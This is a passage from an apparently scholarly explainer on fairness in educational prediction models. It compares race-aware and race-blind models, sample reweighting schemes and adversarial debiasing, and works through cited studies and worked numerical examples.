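Their reasoning is easiest to follow for admissions. Suppose a college has decided how many students to take from each group. Within each group it wants the applicants most likely to do well, so it needs the most accurate ranking it can get. A college that cares more about equity will admit more applicants from the disadvantaged group, but it still wants the most accurate ranking. If race improves the ranking, leaving it out hurts both the college and the strongest students in the disadvantaged group, some of whom the college will pass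 over.

They tested this on a national survey that followed US students from eighth grade in 1988. The 2019 article by Kleinberg and colleagues gives the details. The sample contained 4,274 White and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The models used high school records and test scores to predict whether a student's college GPA would fall below 2.75, and the researchers simulated a college that admits the top half. They then held the share of admitted students with a GPA below 2.75 at 14% and asked how many Black students each model would allow the college to admit:

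| Model | Black share of the admitted class |
|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted to have equal averages for Black and White students | 11% |
| Race-aware | 19% |

Black students made up about 10% of the sample. The race-blind model did badly because it ranked them in the wrong order. High school results related to college results differently for Black and White students, so the model placed some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth when they belonged in the safest tenth.

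The argument therefore depends on more than a difference in starting points. A different constant for group Y raises or lowers all its members' scores equally, so their order stays the same. In the example with three kinds of transcript, a university could lower group Y's cut-off to 35%, but this would only restore the race-blind predictions, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60%. If separate cut-offs are available, race helps only if it also changes the weights on the other inputs. It can do so because the right weights differ by group, or because an input such as neighbourhood was a proxy for race. The survey is only modest evidence that this happens, because it has fewer than 50 Black students in each tenth and its GPAs come from many colleges that may grade differently. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, a US college could not use such lists for admissions.

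The same four researchers set out further limits in a later paper. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in true outcomes + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded outcome and the one that matters. For example, a health programme used predicted medical costs to identify the sickest patients, which produced large racial disparities in who got extra care. In grade prediction, measurement error would include biased marking. Estimation error is the model's error in predicting the recorded outcome. Adding race as an input can reduce estimation error but not measurement error, because the model learns to predict the recorded grade. So race helps a model discount a biased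 input, such as a teacher's letter, but also helps it reproduce a biased outcome, such as an instructor's grade. Much of the disagreement over race-aware grade prediction is about which of these biases is larger.

Rambachan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's builder may not share society's aims. They find that a regulator should still let firms use any predictive trait, but only if firms must disclose their full training data and procedure.

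### With and without: three dropout studies

Most direct comparisons concern dropout. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used first-term records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large US public university to predict which students would not be enrolled a year later. One version of the model had 58 inputs, and the other left out four of them: gender, being the first in the family to attend college, high financial need, and belonging to an underrepresented minority, which here meant anyone neither White nor Asian. They trained both versions on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who entered in fall 2018.

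For residential students, accuracy was 83.9% with and without the four attributes. For online students, it was 75.8% with them and 75.6% without. The models correctly identified 54.1% of residential dropouts in both cases, and 67.3% of online dropouts with the attributes and 67.1% without (these are true negative rates, with staying as the positive outcome). No overall difference was statistically significant, and the gaps between groups hardly changed. The residential model was only slightly more accurate than a model that predicted no dropouts, which would have been right 83.1% of the time.

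Yu and colleagues looked into why the four attributes mattered so little. The better of two explanations is that the attributes barely help predict who drops out. Among residential students, 16.8% of underrepresented students dropped out, compared with 13.7% of the others, and using all four attributes barely improved on guessing the average rate for everyone. The other explanation was that the attributes could already be inferred from the other 54 inputs, but this was true only for gender, and only partly.

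The order of students did change slightly when Yu and colleagues added the attributes. Underrepresented residential students moved an average of 23 places towards lower risk, and White and Asian students moved 13 places towards higher risk. These shifts are tiny in a list of 14,275 students, and online students showed no such difference. Still, the usual fear is that adding race will make a model rate underrepresented students as higher risk, and here they moved the other way.

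It can happen because a model with race compares students who have the same record, and among them the gap between groups may run the other way. Here are some invented figures:

| First-term GPA | Share of minority students | Their dropout rate | Share of other students | Their dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | 35% | 36% | 15% | 40% |
| 2.0 or above | 65% | 8% | 85% | 10% |
| All students | 100% | 17.8% | 100% | 14.5% |

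Minority students drop out more often overall because more of them have low grades, but at either grade level they drop out less often than other students. A model without minority status as an input predicts the same risk for everyone at the same grade level. That risk is too high for minority students, and adding the input lowers their predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest how such a pattern might arise. They imagine two applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT, one from an affluent Chicago suburb with excellent schools and one from a poor, violent neighbourhood in the city. The second has probably needed more effort and persistence to get the same score.

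It is less clear whether this explains the shift that Yu and colleagues found. They added all four attributes at once, and first-generation students moved down by 62 places, so underrepresented students may have moved down mainly because many of them are also first-generation. There is also no reason to expect the same direction for grades. In the College Board's data, Black students earned somewhat lower first-year grades than White students with the same high school average and SAT score, so a race input would lower their predicted grades.

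Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, also found that including these attributes had only marginal effects on performance and fairness, using three years of dropout data from one programme at an Australian university. They conclude that including an attribute matters when it correlates with the outcome and is an important input to the model. A university can check both conditions before it decides. Race is more likely to matter at Berkeley than at the university Yu and colleagues studied, because the groups at Berkeley differ much more in how often they earn an A.

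The choice of algorithm can also matter. In *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* (2024), Pan and Zhang used a national survey of 17,332 US students, 2,714 of whom had dropped out of high school at some point. They trained five kinds of model on data from the start of ninth grade, with and without gender and race. AUC again measures how well a model ranks students by risk.

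| Model | AUC with gender and race | AUC without | Dropouts found with gender and race | Dropouts found without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.713 | 0.744 | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.765 | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 0.752 | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Support vector machine | 0.788 | 0.789 | 71.1% | 71.6% |
| Neural network | 0.786 | 0.787 | 72.4% | 73.7% |

Only logistic regression changed much, and it got worse with the extra inputs. That is strange for such a simple model with thousands of training examples. Because there were few dropouts in the data, Pan and Zhang generated artificial ones for three of the models, including this one, by blending real dropouts. A blend of two students' race codes may not correspond to any race, which might explain the worse result.

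Pan and Zhang tested whether the models flagged different groups at different rates among students with similar family background, eighth-grade maths and school engagement. With gender and race as inputs, the neural network flagged boys and girls at similar rates, but it flagged Black and White students at different rates at cut-offs below about 0.51. Without those inputs, the racial difference almost disappeared, but a difference between boys and girls appeared at cut-offs from about 0.48 to 0.63. They advise developers to publish the range of cut-offs at which a model passes the test. But the test is a version of demographic parity for similar students, so it compares flag rates, not error rates.

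### The case against

The drawbacks of using race as an input matter more if it adds little accuracy. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023), call using demographic data to make predictions "a questionable choice" and recommend using it to check models instead. They do not think the evidence shows that it generally improves predictions, and they suspect that race helped in the admissions study partly because the models there had few other inputs. Researchers cite Yu and colleagues' work from 2020 on both sides. Jiang and Pardos cite one study as evidence that demographic data improve predictions, while Baker and colleagues cite work from the same year as evidence that they make predictions worse. Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, also say it is unclear how much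 these inputs help accuracy, although they are often used.

Baker and colleagues' main practical objection is that an adviser can't do much with race, but can do something about a student's repeated absences. If race or homelessness correlates with absence, a model may put weight on the demographic input and less on attendance, which hides a problem the adviser could have addressed. A fixed trait also keeps lowering a student's prediction after the university has started to help, which Baker and colleagues call "a form of demographic destiny". A university could keep race in the calculation but show advisers only the other inputs, and it could retrain the model every year. But advisers would then find it even harder to explain why students with identical records have different scores.

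The objection about biased grades is harder to answer. Baker and colleagues describe a 2013 conference paper in which adding an unnamed demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. When asked, the researchers said the variable was race. Among students with the same assignment marks and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group received lower course grades. Baker and colleagues regard this as instructors' bias, which the model had learned to predict. The same pattern could appear if those students had scored lower on an exam that wasn't included in the inputs, so it doesn't prove bias. But if Baker and colleagues are right, telling those instructors that the students are at risk could confirm the belief that lowered their grades.

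Racial categories are also crude. Nearly 40% of the students whom Seattle's schools classify as Black speak a language other than English at home, and a single adjustment for "Black" is unlikely to suit both these students and the rest. Students from successful groups can lose out too. A wealthy White student who is failing classes may get a reassuring prediction because most students like him do well. Adding race can also harm small groups. Suppose schools punish both African American and Native American students too harshly, but only African Americans are numerous enough to have their own input. With that input, the model may stop using disciplinary records, which would make predictions worse for Native American students.

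Yu and colleagues favour including the attributes, even though they found only a marginal benefit. They argue that deliberately leaving attributes out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that protects the status quo. Baker and colleagues partly agree, because a model that lists only absences and bad marks can make unequal outcomes look like the students' own fault. But they argue that listing race can do the same harm, because staff may blame a group's culture and overlook what the school is doing. They also point out that a university that leaves race out of the predictor is not ignoring race if it still compares the predictor's errors by race.

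They see less risk where the stakes are low or the student makes the final choice. For example, a tool that suggests colleges could reasonably steer first-generation applicants towards one unusually good at helping such students graduate. Even then, they worry that small nudges, repeated over thousands of applicants, could change who attends which college.

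## Reweighting the training samples

Reweighting leaves the model's inputs alone and changes how much each training example counts. It multiplies the loss for each course grade by a weight before adding it to the total:

total loss = sum of (weight × loss for that grade)

A record with a loss of 2.3 and a weight of 5 adds 11.5 to the total loss, as much as five unweighted copies would, so training does more to correct that prediction.

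The weights play no part once training ends. A university can therefore use race to set the weights and still have a race-blind model. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, designed their weights with this in mind. But "reweighting" is a name for several schemes with different aims:

| Basis of the weight | Formula | Aim |
|---|---|---|
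| Group size | 1 / r, where r is the group's share of the data | Keep large groups from dominating training |
| Past outcome | 1 − d, where d is the group's graduation rate | Improve predictions for groups that have graduated less often |
| Grade | Proportional to 1 / p, where p is the grade's share of all grades | Keep common grades from dominating training |
| Group and grade together | P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y) | Remove the link between group and grade from the training data |

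Jiang and Pardos used the first three at Berkeley. *Inside the Black Box* used weights for each combination of racial group and outcome.

### Weights for whole groups

Under the 1/r scheme, a group that makes up 20% of the data gets a weight of 5, and a group that makes up 0.2%, like Pacific Islanders at Berkeley, gets a weight of 500. Each group's share multiplied by its weight is 1, so all groups count equally. Berkeley's records have eight categories, so Pacific Islanders' share of the total weight would rise from 0.2% to 12.5%.

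In the earlier example of groups X and Y, the race-blind model fitted by ordinary regression had a constant of 0.54, close to group X's 0.6 and far from group Y's 0.3. Weighting the two groups equally moves the constant to the midpoint, 0.45. The overprediction for group Y falls from 0.24 to 0.15 grade points, and the underprediction for group X rises from 0.06 to 0.15. This makes the groups' errors equal in size but raises the average error across all students from about 0.10 to 0.15.

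The extra weight lowered group Y's predictions. Giving a group more weight brings its predictions closer to its actual grades, so a group whose grades the model had overpredicted will tend to lose TPR and gain TNR. If the regression included race, the weights would change nothing in this example, because the model would already have the right constant for each group.

Weighting by graduation rate gives more weight to students in groups with lower rates. Each student's weight is 1 − d, where d is the group's graduation rate. A student in a group with a 95% rate gets a weight of 0.05, and a student in a group with an 80% rate gets 0.20, four times as much. Jiang and Pardos preferred 1 − d to 1/d because it separates the groups more (1/d would give 1.05 and 1.25). However, 1 − d is very sensitive to small changes when graduation rates are high, and a rise from 95% to 97.5% would halve a group's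 weight. The formula also doesn't adjust for group size, so if the group with the 95% rate were ten times as large as the other, it would still carry about 70% of the total weight.

A university that uses predicted grades to recommend courses might choose this scheme as a matter of policy, so that the recommendations work best for students from groups that have graduated less often, even if they work slightly less well for others. At Berkeley, the scheme raised accuracy for African American and Native American students, while weighting by group size helped almost no one except Pacific Islanders.

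Training a separate model for each group is the most extreme form of group weighting, because it gives students outside that group a weight of zero. At Berkeley, this lowered accuracy for every group and gave most groups their lowest TNR of any weighting strategy, although TPR was slightly higher for White, Asian, international and Native American students.

Jiang and Pardos take the uneven results as a sign that the groups' data follow different patterns, and suggest that the pattern for Pacific Islanders is hard to fit. But the groups also differ greatly in size, and Pacific Islanders, at 0.2% of Berkeley's students, number only about 165. Training on equally large random samples from each group would have helped separate the two explanations.

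### Weights for grades

More than half of Berkeley's letter grades are As, so a model can keep its total loss low by leaning towards an A when the transcript is unclear. Jiang and Pardos argue that this leads to worse predictions for groups that more often earn the less common grades. To counter this, they weighted each grade by the inverse of its share of each minibatch, the small set of records the network processes in one training step. If a minibatch has 55% As, 30% Bs and 15% lower grades, the weights are about 0.15, 0.28 and 0.56, so the three categories have equal total weight.

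They report these averages with and without the grade weights:

| | Unweighted | Weighted by grade |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80.12% | 78.39% |
| TNR | 73.13% | 74.91% |

Reweighting halved the difference between TPR and TNR, from 7.0 points to 3.5. For every 1,000 grades, of which about 560 are As, the weighted models underestimated about 10 more students who earned an A and overestimated about 8 fewer who did not. The accuracy formula gives an overall accuracy of about 76.9%, down from 77.0%. The paper describes the TPR and TNR as averages over all its strategies, but the weighted values are identical to those it later reports for the race-blind model alone, so it is unclear which models the averages cover.

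TPR fell and TNR rose in every racial group. The changes were largest for White, Asian and international students, who had started with higher TPRs and lower TNRs than the underrepresented groups, so the groups' error rates moved closer together. Accuracy rose for the four underrepresented groups. That makes sense if the unweighted model had overpredicted their grades, because some students given just over a 50% chance of an A would really have had less than a 50% chance. The paper's conclusion that grade weights improved both TPR and TNR among underrepresented groups contradicts its results, which show a lower TPR in every group.

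A university could get much the same effect as reweighting by moving the cut-off. Suppose there are only two outcomes, an A or less than an A, and 56% of grades are As. Reweighting the samples so that both outcomes have equal total weight multiplies every student's predicted odds of an A by 0.44 / 0.56, or about 0.79. A student with a real 56% chance then gets a prediction of 50%. A 50% cut-off in the weighted model is therefore roughly the same as a 56% cut-off in the unweighted model.

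*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found this with medical data. The researchers used records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. With a cut-off of 50%, ordinary logistic regression identified 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. The researchers then balanced the two outcomes by resampling the training data, which serves the same purpose as weighting. The balanced models identified about 70% to 75% of malignant tumours and correctly classified roughly three quarters of benign ones. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 19.2% gave similar results. The balanced models were no better at ranking patients by risk, and they put the odds of cancer at roughly four times the true level.

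Grade weights can distort probabilities in the same way. If half of all grades are As and 2% are Fs, an F gets 25 times the weight of an A, and the model will greatly exaggerate the chance of failing. This may not matter if the university uses only the yes-or-no prediction, but it shouldn't show students these probabilities. Jiang and Pardos applied grade weights to every model in their later comparisons, including the race-blind default.

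### Weights for group and grade together

Kamiran and Calders compare how often each combination of group and outcome occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Suppose group X has 800 students, of whom 480 earn an A, and group Y has 200, of whom 80 do. Group Y makes up 20% of students, and 56% of all students earn an A. If group and grade were unrelated, 0.2 × 0.56 = 11.2% of students would be A students from group Y. In fact 8% are, so each gets a weight of 0.112 / 0.08 = 1.40. The other weights follow in the same way:

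| Group and grade | Students | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A | 480 | 0.93 | 448 |
| X, less than an A | 320 | 1.10 | 352 |
| Y, A | 80 | 1.40 | 112 |
| Y, less than an A | 120 | 0.73 | 88 |

Both groups now have a weighted A rate of 56% (448 of 800 and 112 of 200). The overall A rate and the groups' sizes haven't changed. Group Y still has only 20% of the total weight, so these weights don't address the scarcity of its samples.

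The weights equalize the rate of A grades between the groups in the training data, which is demographic parity for the recorded grades. They don't guarantee demographic parity for the model's predictions, because the other inputs may still differ between the groups. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on such data is "likely" to discriminate less. The weights also don't require equal TPR or TNR.

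In a model that has race as an input, the weights work much like separate cut-offs. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the rule for logistic regression:

change in a group's log-odds = logit(overall A rate) − logit(group's A rate)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The change is −0.16 for group X and +0.65 for group Y, so a 50% cut-off in the weighted model corresponds to a real chance of 54% for group X and 34% for group Y. The smaller group gets the bigger change because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate.

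In the earlier example with three kinds of transcript, students with middling transcripts had a 60% chance of an A in group X and a 40% chance in group Y. If the groups' overall A rates are also 60% and 40%, a weighted race-aware model would give both sets of students a 56% chance and predict an A for all of them. The race-blind model already predicted an A for all of them without weights, and adding weights would not change its predictions. The weights affect a race-blind model mainly when its inputs act as proxies for race.

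Multiplying a group-size weight by a grade weight, as Jiang and Pardos did, does not have the same effect. In the example with 1,000 students, the weighted A rates would be about 54% in group X and 34% in group Y, almost as far apart as before.

Ionescu and colleagues tested the combined weights on simulated health data, where the positive outcome was a medical event. They generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each set of conditions and included group membership as a model input. The table shows logistic regression results when the smaller group made up 20% of people and the larger group had a base rate of 10%.

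| | Smaller group's base rate 7% | Smaller group's base rate 13.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive predictions | 3.8 → 1.7 points | 4.1 → 2.1 points |
| Gap in TPR | 15.8 → 2.6 points | 10.3 → 2.1 points |
| Change in smaller group's TPR | +11.2 points | −6.1 points |
| Change in larger group's TPR | −2.0 points | about +2 points |

The weights roughly halved the gap in positive predictions and nearly closed the gap in TPR. But when the smaller group had the higher base rate, about three quarters of the improvement in the TPR gap came from a drop in that group's TPR. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case, so anyone checking only accuracy and the size of the gap would have missed this harm. With a decision tree, the weights created a TPR gap of about 4 points where there had been almost none.

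These simulations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Kamiran and Calders had biased records in mind, such as an employment agency's past records that favour White men. If instructors have marked group Y too harshly, raising its predicted grades may bring them closer to what the students achieved. If the lower grades are accurate, the weights will make the model predict more As that students don't earn, and some of those students may miss out on tutoring.

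### When weights do harm or nothing

A very heavy weight makes a model depend on a few people's records. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, worked out the cost for a linear regression in which two groups differ only in their constants, as groups X and Y do. If r is one group's share of the data and s is its share of the total weight, weighting multiplies the variance of the fitted model by

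s² / r + (1 − s)² / (1 − r)

Variance here means how much the model would change if the university had drawn a different sample of students. Giving half the total weight to a group that makes up 20% of students multiplies the variance by about 1.6. Doing the same for a group that makes up 0.2% multiplies it by about 125, which is like cutting a training set from 10,000 students to 80.

Too little weight leaves the model biased towards the larger group, so the best weight is a compromise. If the aim is for both groups to count equally, Holstege and colleagues' formula for the smaller group's best share of the weight is

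best share = (0.5 + η × r) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(k + 1) / (n × gap² × r(1 − r))

In this formula, σ² is the variance in grades that the inputs can't explain, k is the number of inputs, n is the number of students, and the gap is the difference between the groups' constants. With 10,000 students, ten inputs, a gap of 0.3 grade points and an unexplained variance of 0.4, the best share is about 49% for a group that makes up 20% of students, but only about 15% for one that makes up 0.2%. Another drawback, Jiang and Pardos warn, is that a model trained with one very heavily weighted group may learn mainly from that group and too little from the others.

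Weights can also have no effect. They change which errors a model prioritises avoiding when it can't avoid them all, but a large neural network may be able to memorise every training example, reducing its loss to zero whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but their effect had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Stopping training early preserved some of the effect, as did L2 regularization, which penalises large parameter values.

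*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found much the same with a method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. The networks already fitted that group's training examples almost perfectly, so the extra emphasis did not improve their poor accuracy on new ones. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that very wide networks trained to fit all their data end up as nearly the same model whether or not the training examples are reweighted. Regularization changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

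Berkeley's network had not reached that point, since the grade weights changed its error rates. A university can check its own model by calculating the training loss for each group. If the loss is close to zero for the group the university wants to help, heavier weights are unlikely to change the model's predictions much.

*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that weights still work for models that can't fit all their training data, but the right weight depends on the model's size. It studies a linear model that separates a common outcome from a rare one. If the rare outcome makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight for it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. But if the model has one adjustable number for every five training examples, equalizing the two outcomes' error rates takes a weight of 7. With two or more adjustable numbers for every five examples, no weight equalizes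 them.

Stromberg and colleagues therefore recommend heavier weights than the usual formula gives, because they want equal error rates for two outcomes. Holstege and colleagues often recommend lighter ones, because they want the lowest average loss for a chosen mix of groups. Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020), in *FAIR*, criticise more generally the use of weights fixed before training, because such weights take no account of the model or its loss function. Holstege and colleagues instead try different weights and keep those that work best on validation data. This is difficult for the groups that need it most, because they have little validation data. Berkeley's test semester had only about 150 enrolments by Pacific Islanders, and its validation semester was about the same size overall.

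Finally, the 1/r formula gives extra weight to any small category, whether or not its students are disadvantaged. That includes successful groups and categories that aren't really groups, such as Berkeley students who declined to state their race. These students account for 5.55% of enrolments, so each would get a weight of about 18, and together they would count as much as all White students. McConvey and colleagues saw a similar mistake at an Ontario college, where two methods that adjusted a finished model's predictions treated small groups as disadvantaged and ended up favouring students who were already doing well.

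## Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing adds a term to the training loss, whereas reweighting rescales the existing terms. The new term measures how well another model can predict a student's race from the grade predictor's internal numbers. Training then adjusts the grade predictor so that its internal numbers are useful for predicting grades but not race.

### Encoder, grade head and adversary

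The method divides the network into three parts. The encoder turns a student's record into a list of numbers called the hidden state. At Berkeley, the encoder is the LSTM and the hidden state is its running summary. The grade head turns the hidden state into grade probabilities. The adversary turns the same hidden state into a probability for each race category in the university's records.

The race loss works like the grade loss, but uses the probability that the adversary gave to the student's recorded race. Jiang and Pardos combine the two losses like this:

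total loss = grade loss − α × race loss

Because of the minus sign, the encoder can lower the total loss by making the adversary's predictions worse. The coefficient α sets how much the adversary's loss counts. Suppose that discarding whether a student took advanced Spanish would raise the grade loss by 0.02 and the race loss by 0.10. This lowers the total loss if α is above 0.2. Discarding the student's earlier maths grades might raise the grade loss by 0.30 and the race loss by only 0.05, which lowers the total only if α is above 6. As α rises, the encoder therefore first discards information that reveals a lot about race and little about grades. If α is too high, it also discards information needed to predict grades.

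The main attraction of adversarial debiasing is that nobody has to list the proxies for race, because training finds them. Training the adversary requires every student's race, so a university that doesn't record race can't use the method. But after training, the university can discard the adversary, and the grade predictor doesn't need race as an input.

### Training the adversary

The equation above gives only the encoder's objective. If training adjusted all three parts to minimise it, the adversary would learn to maximise its own error. It could predict "Pacific Islander" with near certainty for everyone and be wrong about 99.8% of Berkeley's students. The race loss would be very large even though the encoder had removed no information about race, and any competent model could still predict race from the hidden state.

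The adversary therefore needs its own objective, which is to minimise the race loss. Jiang and Pardos give no separate equation for this, but they describe penalising the model with "negative gradients" from the adversary's loss, which suggests that they trained the adversary properly. They report neither the value of α nor the adversary's accuracy, so readers can't tell how much race information the encoder removed.

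One way to give the two sides opposite objectives is to alternate between two steps:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the adversary to lower the race loss.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and adjust the encoder and grade head to lower the total loss.

Gradient reversal is another way, and it does both in a single step. A gradient lists how fast a loss would rise if each weight increased, and training normally moves each weight the opposite way. A gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the hidden state to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −α on its way back to the encoder. Each step therefore moves the adversary's weights to lower the race loss and the encoder's weights to raise it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a model that uses such a layer with an adversary that predicts gender. The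 adversary's learning rate is five times the encoder's, which should help the adversary adapt as the hidden state changes.

Even with opposite objectives, the encoder may end up helping the adversary, because information about race often helps to predict the outcome. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, added a term to prevent this. If g is the gradient of the prediction loss and h is the gradient of the adversary's loss, both for the predictor's weights, training moves those weights against

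g − (the part of g that lies along h) − α × h

Without the middle term, a small step changes the adversary's loss in proportion to α|h|² − g·h, which is negative whenever improving the predictions helps the adversary enough. The middle term cancels g·h, leaving a change proportional to α|h|², so small steps by the predictor can never lower the adversary's loss.

### What a perfect result would guarantee

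An adversary that learns nothing from the hidden state can still learn the size of each group. Its best strategy is then to give every student the same probabilities, equal to the groups' shares of the data. Its average loss is

chance loss = −(sum over groups of share × log(share))

For two groups that make up 80% and 20% of students, the chance loss is 0.50. If the hidden state carried any information about race, the best possible adversary could get below 0.50, so if it can't, the hidden state is independent of race. Zhang and colleagues proved this for an adversary that reads a model's predictions, and the same argument works for a hidden state.

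If the hidden state is independent of race, the grade head's predictions are too, because the head receives only the hidden state. This gives demographic parity when the model predicts every student's grade in the same course. But if one group takes more of the courses in which As are common, its overall rate of predicted As can still be higher.

Equalized odds is a different target. Take the two invented groups of 100 students from the start, in which 60% and 40% of students earn an A. As training removes information about race, the error rates could change like this:

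| | TPR and TNR, 60% group | TPR and TNR, 40% group | Predicted As | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 80%, 70% | 70%, 80% | 60 and 40 | 76% |
| Race information partly removed | 75%, 75% | 75%, 75% | 55 and 45 | 75% |
| Race information fully removed | 70%, 80% | 80%, 70% | 50 and 50 | 74% |

Partial removal happens to achieve equalized odds here, and full removal achieves demographic parity. The TPR range is 10 points both with no adversary and with full removal, but full removal changes which group's capable students are underestimated more often.

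No useful model can meet both criteria when base rates differ. If every group has the same TPR and TNR, then

gap in predicted As = gap in base rates × (TPR + TNR − 1)

If two groups have the same true positive and true negative rates but their base rates differ by 20 points, the gap in predicted As is zero only when the two rates add up to 100%, as they would with random guessing.

The adversary in the Berkeley model received only the hidden state, but Jiang and Pardos evaluated the model by its ranges of TPR and TNR across groups. Because base rates differ between Berkeley's groups, removing all information about race from the hidden state would have pushed the error rates apart. The adversarial model still had the narrowest ranges in their comparison. Jiang and Pardos attribute this to "bias-free" representations, but the encoder more likely removed only part of the information about race.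 Berkeley's underrepresented groups started with lower TPRs and higher TNRs, like the 40% group in the table, so partial removal would bring the rates closer together. A university that used the same method with a higher α might get wider ranges.

### Showing the adversary the true grade

To aim for equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the true outcome as well as the prediction. In the invented example, an adversary given only whether a student earned an A can predict the student's group correctly 60% of the time, because 60 of the 100 A students come from one group and 60 of the other 100 students come from the other. The grade predictor can't lower that figure, but it can be trained so that its prediction adds no information about the group beyond what the true grade provides, which is what equalized odds requires. For equal opportunity, training the adversary only on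 students who earned an A is enough.

This takes no extra data, because the university already has past students' grades. For example, Berkeley's adversary could have taken as input the predicted probability of an A in each course and the grade the student actually earned.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on US census records. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year (the positive outcome), and the adversary predicted the person's gender.

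| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, women | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| TPR, men | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| TNR, women | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| TNR, men | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy, everyone | 86.0% | 84.5% |

The TPR gap shrank from 8 points to 1 and the TNR gap from nearly 7 points to less than 1. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant. But the model identified only 2 more high-earning women, while identifying 222 fewer high-earning men. Women received 195 more predictions of a high income, and 193 of them were wrong. If a university used such a model to offer places in advanced courses, capable women would gain almost nothing.

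The model in this test had gender as an input. A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with simulated data and demographic parity as the goal, shows why that can help. The data contain two groups, coded r = 0 and r = 1, and a score u that is on average one point higher in the second group. Ordinary logistic regression gave log-odds of about 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary, it gave 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r offsets the second group's one-point advantage, so the model could still use the score to compare people within each group. Without r, it would have had to ignore the score, because any weight on u would give the groups different predictions.

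Berkeley's adversarial model has no race input, so its encoder hides race mainly by discarding information. Adding race as an input might preserve more accuracy, but the model would then treat students unequally by race, as any race-aware model does.

### What an adversary can miss

The guarantee depends on having the best possible adversary. Zhang and colleagues' proof that training will reach that point also assumes that both models converge and that the adversary's loss has a simple mathematical shape. They acknowledge that neural networks rarely meet the second assumption. An adversary that is too simple may predict race no better than chance even when plenty of information about race remains.

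Jiang and Pardos describe their adversary as one more output layer on top of the hidden state. Such an adversary can only multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results, so it can miss differences between groups that don't affect the averages. For example, suppose one number is close to 0 for everyone in group X, and close to either −1 or +1, equally often, for students in group Y. The number separates the groups perfectly, but the adversary will find nothing because the average is 0 in both. With such an adversary, the groups' scores for an A may have the same average but different spreads, so different shares of each group can still end up above the cut-off.

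Adversarial debiasing can also miss small groups. Knowing exactly which students belong to a group that makes up 20% of the data lowers the adversary's average loss by 0.50, but for a group that makes up 0.2%, like Pacific Islanders at Berkeley, it lowers the loss by only about 0.014. The adversary's loss could therefore be very close to chance even if every Pacific Islander were identifiable from the hidden state, and hiding them would barely improve the encoder's training objective. Weighting the race loss by group size would give small groups more influence, though the adversary would still have few examples to learn from.

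An adversary may also fail because of a programming error. To check for this in models that predict students' next answers, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, reduced the adversarial strength to a tenth, and the adversary in one model then learned to predict gender. A stricter test is to freeze the finished encoder and train a new, more complex model to predict race from the hidden states of students it hasn't seen. The adversary used in training is unreliable for this test because the encoder has adapted specifically to it.

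### Results that change from run to run

Adversarial training updates two models with opposing objectives, whereas ordinary training lowers one loss. Suppose the adversary has learned that a high value in the hidden state indicates group X. The encoder can raise the race loss by giving high values to group Y instead. The adversary then misclassifies nearly everyone, but the hidden state contains as much information about race as before. Once the adversary has learned the new pattern, the encoder can switch back. The two models may repeat this cycle for a long time, so the result depends on when training stops.

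Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because training quickly breaks down with the wrong settings. At first, many of their census models ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, even though they gave the adversary the true outcome. Raising α steadily during training while making the predictor's steps smaller helped.

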